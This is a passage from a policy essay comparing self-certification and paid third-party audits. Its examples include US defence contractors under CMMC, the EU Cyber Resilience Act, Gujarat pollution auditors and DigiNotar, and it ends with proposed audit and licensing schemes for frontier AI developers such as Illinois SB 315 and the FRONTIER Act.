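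The auditors did not choose the contractors at random, so the result gives no reliable failure rate for the other 12,000. Nine failures out of nine would still be surprising if most contractors had complied. If half had met every requirement, the chance of nine randomly chosen contractors all failing would have been 1 in 512. The failures do not show how many contractors had lied, because a missing safeguard looks the same whether the contractor overlooked the gap or concealed it.

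Part of the fault lay with the department. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract, did not always know which contracts involved controlled information, and did not always mark the documents that contained it. A machine shop could leave a computer out of its declaration because nobody had told it that the drawings on that computer needed protection. The firm lacked knowledge that the government had. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that contractors were still complaining about inconsistent marking seven years later.

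The standard also has gaps that honest certification doesn't fix. It requires contractors to enforce a minimum password complexity but lets them choose the minimum, so a contractor with fairly weak passwords could truthfully declare that it met the requirement. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and accounts that lock after three failed logins. The department's chief information office refused, arguing that federal rules on controlled information prohibited it from demanding more.

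### A score that starts at 110

An interim rule that took effect on 30 November 2020 (Federal Register, 2024) made self-certification more precise. It required contractors to assess themselves by a set method and post the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how dangerous the gap is. Because many requirements are worth more than one point, a contractor that met none of the requirements would score −203.

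Suppose the machine shop finds three gaps. It loses three points because the software that encrypts its drawings has not passed the government's tests. It loses one point because its accounts do not lock after repeated wrong passwords, and another because it has never rehearsed its response to an attack. The shop posts a score of 105.

An outside engineer then notices an old file server that the shop left out of its security plan, although staff still use it to send drawings to the workshop. The server fails four requirements worth five points each, because it has no recent security updates, no protection against malicious software, no logs, and no control over which USB sticks people plug in. The shop's score should have been 85. Nobody lied, and the shop's answers about its other computers were accurate.

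Under the rules the department adopted later, a contractor handling controlled information needs at least 88 points to qualify even conditionally. It can postpone fixing only minor gaps and must close them within 180 days. The shop would qualify at 105 but not at 85.

The points are also a rough measure of danger. The shop loses the same five points whether one server or a whole office lacks updates, because a requirement counts as met only if the shop meets it everywhere. Two firms with a score of 85 may also face very different risks if one makes brackets and the other makes guidance systems.

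### The creation of CMMC

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response to the Inspector General's findings and an act of Congress that ordered a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. CMMC added few new security requirements for most contractors. Its purpose was to check whether they were meeting existing ones.

The first version of the Defense Department's CMMC programme, released in January 2020, had five levels and required outside assessors even for companies with the least sensitive information. Contractors objected to its complexity and especially to the cost of outside assessments. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defence industry, according to GAO, and many shared these concerns. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels that allowed more companies to assess themselves.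 *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, from the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, describes the change as a way to reduce the resources smaller companies would need.

The department made this version final in October 2024, in a rule titled Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
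|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that is critical | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it meets the requirements, so an outside certificate never fully replaces the company's own statement. An assessor who visits in March 2026 cannot know whether the company will still be installing updates in March 2028. The annual affirmation is supposed to cover the years in between.

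CMMC began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, with a three-year phase-in planned. For the first year it relied mainly on self-assessment. Under the plan, contractors would generally need an outside assessment from 10 November 2026 to win contracts involving defence-related controlled information.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, four months before that date, the department suspended the requirement. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), justifies the suspension by arguing that CMMC's costs and paperwork were driving innovative companies out of defence work and would delay equipment for the armed forces. The law firm Troutman's summary, *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), adds that the department cited a severe shortage of outside assessors. GAO had warned in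 March that the department had no plan for such a shortage.

The suspension removed much of the checking but none of the 110 security requirements. Contractors with controlled information still have to meet them all, post their scores, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and have a senior official affirm compliance every year. The department said it would enforce the standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". It also suspended Level 3, in which its own staff assess contractors.

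Lawyers disagreed about whether the department could still require outside assessments. Fuentes and colleagues advised that it could do so for a particular contract at its discretion, while Troutman read the instructions as allowing only self-assessments in new contracts. Both warned contractors not to relax. According to Fuentes and colleagues, the suspension increases a contractor's legal risk, because an executive who signs a false affirmation no longer has an assessor's report to point to.

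#### What the cost estimates include

The argument for the suspension was mainly about money, and the estimates in circulation measured different things.

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, highest estimate | $117,768 | An outside Level 2 assessment of a larger company, with the annual affirmations that go with it |
| Defense Department, as cited by Holland & Knight | About $105,000 | An outside assessment |
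| Holland & Knight, small company | $148,200 | Meeting the 110 requirements, first year |
| Holland & Knight, larger company | $543,400 | Meeting the 110 requirements, first year |
| Small Business Administration, outside assessment | About $593,800 | Total cost of compliance for a small firm that needs an outside assessor |
| Small Business Administration, self-assessment | About $388,600 | Total cost of compliance for a small firm that can assess itself |

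The Defense Department left the cost of meeting the requirements out of its estimate because contractors had already been obliged to meet them for years. There is logic in this, since a company that had told the truth about its security should have needed to pay only for the assessment. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that promotes small firms' interests, included what companies say they spend to comply. That figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to stay in defence work, but much of it is the cost of security that the company had already promised.

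The difference in coverage explains only part of the gap. By Holland & Knight's figures, an assessment and a first year of security work would cost a small firm about $253,000, still less than half the SBA's estimate.

By the SBA's figures, CMMC costs a firm that assesses itself $388,600, about 35 per cent less than the $593,800 it costs a firm that needs an outside assessor. The comparison is imperfect, because firms that may assess themselves generally hold less sensitive information and may need less elaborate systems. But if it is roughly right, about two-thirds of the cost remains without an outside assessor. A small company that could not afford $593,800 may not be able to afford $388,600 either, unless it does less than it certifies.

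#### Responses and the task force

The department gave a task force 60 days to review CMMC and asked companies for their views. The task force's members come from several Pentagon offices, the White House and the SBA, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), so it includes the agency behind the highest cost estimate. The law firm Clark Hill reported that officials had not ruled out cancelling the programme.

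More than 1,100 responses arrived, running to over 10,000 pages. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. That is a count of those who chose to write in, many of whom would save money, and support for reform covers very different wishes. The respondents included:

- Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, for an association of university technology staff, which asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts;
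- The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits the assessors, which supported reform but defended the programme's progress;
- PreVeil, a company that sells encrypted email and file storage to contractors, which proposed that firms keep assessing themselves but back their answers with evidence.

In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who formerly held Davies's post, argued against loosening the standard. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, had earlier called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity" (MITRE, 2024), speaking partly as a contractor that would itself face the assessments.

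Davies had two criticisms of CMMC besides its cost. The first was that an assessment describes one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. This applies at least as strongly to the self-assessments that replaced outside visits, since a Level 2 self-assessment also happens once every three years. The second was that CMMC protects information but does nothing to keep a production line running during an attack. That criticism is about the standard, and compliance with a better standard would need checking too. According to Harper, Davies acknowledged at a cybersecurity conference in September that the department still had to work out how to prove that companies were following the rules.

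By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Mandatory outside assessment was still on hold in December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the department. The firm argues that officials bypassed public rulemaking when they ordered the pause, according to *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026). The firm has a financial stake in the outcome, but that doesn't affect whether the department followed the correct procedure.

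### What contractors think of their own scores

US defense contractors are reporting higher cybersecurity scores but are less confident that those scores are accurate. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in which the average score was +51, up from +33 in 2025. The share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in the latest survey. Only 1 per cent felt completely prepared for certification.

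CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services (MeriTalk, 2026) and profits when contractors doubt their own compliance. But a different firm conducted the survey, and a 24-point drop is too large to be sampling error if the surveys reached similar companies each year.

The survey took place in May, two months before the suspension, so the suspension cannot have caused the loss of confidence. More likely, contractors expected an assessor within the year and began to look at their systems more carefully. If so, the prospect of a check was exposing honest mistakes before most companies had met an assessor. The survey did not test this explanation, and rising publicity about fraud cases could have had the same effect.

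The low scores count somewhat in favour of self-certification. The average was below zero in every year before 2025, and a company determined to deceive its customer would hardly report a negative number. Many contractors were evidently willing to admit large gaps when the rules required them to post a score but set no minimum. The rise since then is harder to interpret. Contractors may have improved their security, or they may have judged themselves more generously as a minimum of 88 approached, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

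For a second survey, *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026), the cybersecurity company Kiteworks questioned 273 defence firms in roughly the two weeks after the suspension. Only 29 per cent could show both a current score and a platform that outsiders had audited. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*, the platform had to be authorised under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. This second criterion needs some care, because Kiteworks sells such a platform and a contractor that keeps its drawings on its own well-protected servers does not need one.

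The survey's other results support both sides of the dispute. Among lower-tier subcontractors, 55 per cent had lost a bid or been disqualified over Level 2 requirements, compared with 31 per cent of prime contractors, which supports the claim that CMMC was hurting smaller suppliers most. Yet Kiteworks reported that 84 per cent of the firms worried about being liable for errors in a self-assessment that no assessor had checked. In the CyberSheath survey, 90 per cent of contractors favoured a legal minimum for cybersecurity, and about three-quarters thought their cybersecurity budgets were at least adequate. Most of these companies wanted help in meeting the requirements rather than exemption from them, and 74 per cent asked for an easier process.

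### The software attestation form

The US government tried a lighter form of self-certification for the software it buys. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to get into at least nine federal agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an order on the security of federal software. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producer had vouched for how it was made.

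The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian agencies' networks, published a common form in March 2024. On it, a producer declared that it:

- built its software in protected environments, with measures such as a second proof of identity for staff;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy;
- kept records of where the components came from;
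- used automated tools or similar methods to look for vulnerabilities, and dealt with the ones it found.

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the declaration. A wilfully false statement could lead to prosecution. The company did not have to attach evidence, though an agency could ask for it. It could also submit an accredited assessor's report in place of its own declaration. A company that could not vouch for every required practice had to say which ones it lacked and how it would make up for them, and an agency could then seek permission to keep using its software.

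The form made a named person responsible and reached thousands of products at very little cost to the government. But "good faith" is difficult to disprove, and the declaration covered only how a company worked, so a producer could follow every listed practice and still ship a program with a serious flaw.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered changes that would have filled the largest gap. Producers would have had to send evidence with the form, CISA would have checked a selection of the forms, and the government could have referred those that failed to the attorney general. President Trump cancelled those changes in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement for the form itself, saying it was unproven and burdensome and put compliance ahead of security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

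The budget office had a point about the lack of proof. The government had collected signed declarations for less than two years, and it dropped the programme of checks that could have shown how many were true. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether software companies declare honestly.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union relies on self-certification even more widely but backs it with powers that the software form lacked. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most products that contain software or connect to a network, from toys to accounting programs. The manufacturer must assess the product's risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time.

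The amount of outside checking depends on the product. The manufacturer of an ordinary product, such as a photo-editing program, assesses it itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark required for sale in the EU. The European Commission expects about 90 per cent of products to fall into this group. Makers of more sensitive products, including password managers and home routers, can assess their own products only if they fully apply a recognised standard or certification scheme. Firewalls and some other security products always need an outside assessment, and the Commission can require certification for a few critical products, such as smartcards.

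This arrangement focuses assessors' time where a failure would do the most damage, much as the CMMC levels were supposed to. It also lets companies skip outside checks only if they use a precise standard. A router company that follows its own methods can still sell its product, but it has to persuade an outside assessor that those methods work.

National market surveillance authorities check products after they go on sale. They can demand the technical file behind a declaration, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years, and can test the product. If it fails, they can order the manufacturer to fix it, or have it withdrawn from the market. They can also act against a product that meets all the requirements but still presents a significant risk. Fines reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security requirements,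 and €5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities misleading information.

| | US defence contractors since July 2026 | US software form, 2024 to January 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the signature | Security plan and a posted score | None, unless an agency asked | Technical file |
| Outside check beforehand | None as a general rule | Optional | Required for some sensitive products |
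| Check afterwards | Selected government assessments | Planned, then cancelled | Authorities can demand the file and test the product |
| Consequence if false | Damages and penalties under the False Claims Act | Prosecution for a wilful falsehood | Correction, withdrawal from sale, fines |

The European design is the most complete, but it has hardly begun to operate. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, but will not have to declare conformity until 11 December 2027. Its effect will depend on how many products the authorities test. A maker of cheap cameras that sells through online marketplaces may expect the authorities never to contact it, and may have closed by the time they try to collect a fine.

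### Checking and its price

Self-certification can cover far more firms than government inspectors could visit. The American defence industry has some 200,000 companies, so at 1,000 government assessments a year, it would take 200 years to assess each company once. Scoring themselves also leads some companies to examine their systems for the first time, and it gave the Defense Department figures that it lacked in 2019. Executives who must sign the form have a personal reason to question their technical staff before submitting it.

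A signed declaration is weak evidence about the firms that most need attention. A careful machine shop and a careless one might both report a score of 105, and the careless one may even report a higher score because it looked less hard for problems. To tell them apart, buyers need information that the shop did not choose, such as a test, a visit or a former employee's complaint. They need it whether the shop is mistaken or lying, although penalties are much more useful against lies.

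The suspension of CMMC is evidence about the cost of checking more than about its value. The department did not argue that contractors' own scores were reliable or that outside assessors failed to find problems, and it kept the 110 requirements and some government visits. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that assessors had been finding violations of export rules that contractors did not know about. However, the cost of outside assessors does not fully explain the decision, because the department also suspended Level 3, where its own staff do the assessments. It may have done so because a company needs an outside Level 2 certificate before it can apply for Level 3.

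Price can still be a good reason not to check a particular firm. An outside assessment at $105,000 every three years costs $35,000 a year. If a theft of the shop's drawings would do $2 million of damage, the assessment pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 1.75 percentage points, which is a lot to expect for a maker of brackets. If a theft of another company's files would do $200 million of damage, a reduction of about 0.0175 percentage points is enough. The department designed CMMC's levels to separate companies in roughly this way, but since July companies of the second kind have generally assessed themselves too, unless the government selects them for a visit.

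## Third-party certification and who pays the assessor

A buyer who doubts the score a machine shop gave itself can ask for an outside assessment. An assessor who starts by listing every device on the network will probably find the file server that the shop forgot. If the manager knows about the server and hopes nobody will ask, the assessor can refuse to sign. Refusing takes independence as well as the skill to find the server, but the shop usually chooses and pays the assessor.

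An assessor chosen and paid by the firm it assesses has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an assessor would lose $500,000 in future fees by failing a client, and $5 million of other business if customers learned that it had passed a client it should have failed. An assessor that cared only about money would pass the client whenever the chance of exposure was below 10 per cent, even without a bribe. Even if every assessor is sincere, some will be stricter than others, and firms that can choose will tend to hire the lenient ones.

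Bond ratings provide some evidence of this. Rating agencies once earned their money from investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's began charging them too. So who paid seems to have affected the ratings, but the comparison can't establish which ratings were right, since the earlier, lower ones may have been too harsh.

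### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India avoided that problem because the researchers measured the factories' pollution themselves. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their smoke and waste water and report to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

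They left about half of 473 factories under the usual system, in which a factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. For the other half they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers from technical colleges went back to some factories, chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
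- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. So out of 100 such factories, at least 52 of the 93 with a clean report were over the limit. A clean report was almost worthless as evidence, because it lowered the chance of a violation only from 59 per cent to about 56 per cent.

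Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Some auditors worked under both the old and new rules at the same time. They reported honestly under the new rules but kept giving false readings under the old ones, so lack of skill can't explain the false readings.

Pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its auditors.

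The changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than many factories had been paying, and some auditors may have measured properly because they could finally afford to. Smoke is also relatively easy to check, because a second engineer can repeat a reading a few weeks later and expect a similar number. Two honest experts might disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are good enough.

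### The assessors of defence contractors

Under the Defense Department's CMMC scheme, a contractor that needs an outside assessment chooses an authorised firm and pays it, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. To limit conflicts of interest, the rules bar an assessor from assessing a company that it helped to prepare in the previous three years, but they don't address the incentive to be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

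The Cyber AB, a private body, authorises the assessors under a contract with the department. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) summarises the Inspector General's audit of this arrangement. Auditors checked 11 assessment firms against the 12 requirements for authorisation and found good documentation for ten of the requirements. But the Cyber AB had authorised two firms that had not signed the required agreement and code of conduct, and four firms without confirmation that the person in charge of quality control held the right certificates. Neither the department nor the Cyber AB had a formal process for confirming that a firm met all 12 requirements.

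These are failures of paperwork at a handful of firms. The audit examined how assessors got their authority, not whether they passed contractors who should have failed. Finding that out would require repeating a sample of assessments, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Still, the people running the scheme had not checked whether the assessors had signed their own statements, even though the scheme exists because contractors' signed statements had proved unreliable.

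The shortage of assessors was the larger problem. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that 103 assessment firms were authorised in May 2026. One executive, whose company is not an assessor, estimated that about 1 per cent of the 100,000 contractors that needed a Level 2 certificate had one. If that estimate is right and each certificate lasts three years, each firm would have to complete more than 320 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. Contractors were already booking months ahead, and the department cited the shortage when it suspended the requirement in July.

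A shortage of assessors helps in one way, because an assessor with a long waiting list can fail a client without losing income. But it also raises prices and tempts assessors to hurry.

### Website certificates and DigiNotar

Browser makers have relied on paid auditors for much longer. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital statement that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browser makers such as Google and Mozilla decide which authorities to trust, and to stay on the list, an authority must pass regular audits by an auditor it chooses and pays.

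Attackers broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in the summer of 2011. PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited the company and certified it against the European standard for certificate authorities. The attackers issued themselves more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Some 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian, connected using that certificate. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public found out at the end of August, after an Iranian user's browser rejected the Google certificate.

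In *Operation Black Tulip* (2011), the security firm Fox-IT reported that the servers it examined had no antivirus software. The public web servers ran outdated programs, and one weak password gave access to every server that issued certificates. A competent assessor should notice gaps like these.

The auditors may have checked exactly what the standard required, and nobody has shown that they lied. The industry adopted detailed network security rules for certificate authorities only after the breach. An audit against the earlier rules could therefore be accurate and still give little evidence of whether an attacker could get in.

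The browser makers Google, Mozilla and Microsoft penalized DigiNotar within days of the news by removing it from their lists of trusted authorities, which made its certificates useless. The company went bankrupt on 20 September.

They have used this power several times since. In 2016 Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. It also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. That refusal corresponds to the $5 million loss in the earlier example, which makes leniency not worth the risk for the auditor. Mozilla, which had relied on the audit but not paid for it, imposed the penalty.

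Browser makers also stopped depending so heavily on auditors. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where a bank can search for certificates it never requested. Even so, large authorities are harder to punish than small ones. Google decided in 2017 to withdraw trust from Symantec, one of the biggest, but took more than a year to finish because so many websites needed time to replace their certificates.

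### Private regulators for AI

The best-known proposals for AI would give outside assessors more power than these auditors have and put the government in charge of licensing them. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe the fullest version. It works as follows:

1. A government decides what results it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle.
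2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those results.
3. Each company must buy the services of one licensed regulator, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the company and can collect fines.
5. The government audits the private regulators and can take away their licences.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, while industry bodies that have the skill do not answer to voters. Under their plan, elected governments would set the goals and private regulators would compete to find cheap ways of meeting them. Competition should also attract investment in new tools, such as software that samples a company's transactions automatically. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that such regulators would oversee.

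Hadfield and Clark respond to the worry about leniency by saying that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that failed to achieve the government's results would lose its licence. This is convincing for fraud, which a government can count every month, but much less so for catastrophes, since even a careless company can go many years without one. If the government cannot observe quality, it cannot stop private regulators from competing by lowering it. It would have to test them in some other way, perhaps by hiding known flaws in a model and counting how many they found.

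*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification. A developer that meets a private body's standards and is audited each year would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could not have used it against claims over the attack on Hugging Face.

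To discourage leniency, Ball proposes letting the government revoke a private body's licence if it finds the body negligent. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid a body known for being lax, because it could lose its protection through another client's carelessness.

The remedy works only if the government is willing to use it. If most of the leading developers shared one private body, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits on the same day, and officials might well hesitate, much as Google had to go slowly with Symantec. Revocation also comes after the negligence, and probably after the harm. A developer that does not expect to lose many lawsuits has little reason to join. Ball also acknowledges that many of the people qualified to work for such a body will come from AI companies and may own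 shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, or limiting how many of the staff can come from the industry.

### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues in its AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that both proposals leave the main conflict of interest in place, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would still pay, but an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

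Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $5 billion and estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of paying the full amount. The expected cost is $50 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $25 million a year to the insurer, which can require it as a condition of cover or offer a lower premium for it. Insurers may also invest in safety that no single client would pay for. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours too, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any one owner does.

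An insurer whose cover stops at $5 billion loses the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $5 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller. Trout (2024) therefore proposes that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers according to the risk they create. Participation would be compulsory above a certain level of computing power. Trout concedes that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A regulator could require a minimum amount of this cover before licensing a developer.

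AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to insurers not knowing which models their clients use, how the clients govern them, or whether the precautions that clients describe exist. Cyber insurance had the same problem. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security, so insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it.

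That comparison is a serious objection, though it applies best to the thousands of companies that use AI. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and an insurer with billions of dollars at stake could afford to send a team into each of them. But insurers normally use premiums from many clients to pay for the losses of a few, which is harder with so few clients. The team would also need the same scarce skills as any other auditor, so insurance would improve the assessor's motives but would not remove the shortage of qualified assessors.

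### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting on 1 January 2028.

Each developer hires its own auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. No public body licenses or approves the auditor.

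These independence rules forbid the crudest kinds of influence, such as paying a bonus for a clean report. But nothing in the audit rules removes the main one, the developer's freedom to hire a different firm the year after a critical report. Gujarat's factories had the same freedom. The rule on financial interests refers to the auditing firm and does not expressly cover shares that individual auditors own, although the report has to disclose those auditors' conflicts of interest.

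The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main requirements, which include following its own safety framework. The auditor also describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for the framework have real authority. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

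Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and its attorney general receive a redacted copy too. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Illinois could come much closer to the Gujarat reforms by amending its law to have the emergency agency assign and pay auditors. Levi and colleagues note that the agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. With the amendment, it could use the same fees to pay the auditors.

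### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, goes further than Illinois by providing for someone to judge whether a developer's plan is adequate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with bipartisan support. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that turned Ball's ideas into model legislation, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

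The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, under independence rules nearly identical to those in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

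The licensed verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

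For less urgent problems, the verifier has little power. The bill's section on verifiers would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to retain a verifier, give it access or answer its reports. It sets no separate fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the department could require corrective action through later regulations.

The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would therefore have to weigh new medicines against possible deaths, a question of values on which it has no special authority. The department would have some control, because it must approve each verifier's methods before granting a licence. But the bill gives neither the firm nor the department a method for making the comparison.

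The bill is surprisingly vague about who pays the verifier. The developer retains the verifier, but the section on verifiers has no rule about fees or about whether a developer can dismiss one it dislikes. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the department would write within 180 days. The GAO, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent in practice, so the bill's sponsors evidently see the risk that they might not be.

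The bill does have an equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements, since the department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". It could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. These powers matter more because the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but with it the bill has to rely almost entirely on the fear of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest.

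The bill would also block states from imposing their own requirements on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among the statutes this clause targets. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

### Connecticut and California

Two states have considered voluntary certification closer to Ball's model. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a weaker version in the spring as part of a broad AI law. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations for a pilot lasting several years. A certificate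 would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely.

Connecticut's approach gives developers less reason to take part, but it does less damage if the certificates are worthless, because a court can still look at what the company actually did. It could also produce the first American evidence on how competing AI verifiers behave. However, the state would need to check some certified companies itself to learn whether the certificates are accurate.

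| Scheme | Who picks and pays the assessor | Who licenses the assessor | Who can dismiss the assessor | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Nobody | The developer, at least by hiring another firm the next year | Compliance with the law and the developer's own plan |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | Nobody | The developer, at least by hiring another firm the next year | Compliance with the developer's own plan |
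| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer picks; the bill has no rule on fees | Commerce Department | The department can revoke the licence; the bill has no rule on dismissal by the developer | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the company | Consumer-protection department | The company, if it gives up the legal benefit | Whether the company meets an outside standard |
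| California SB 813 (failed) | Typically the developer | Attorney general | The developer, if it gave up the legal benefit | Whether the developer meets the private organisation's standards |

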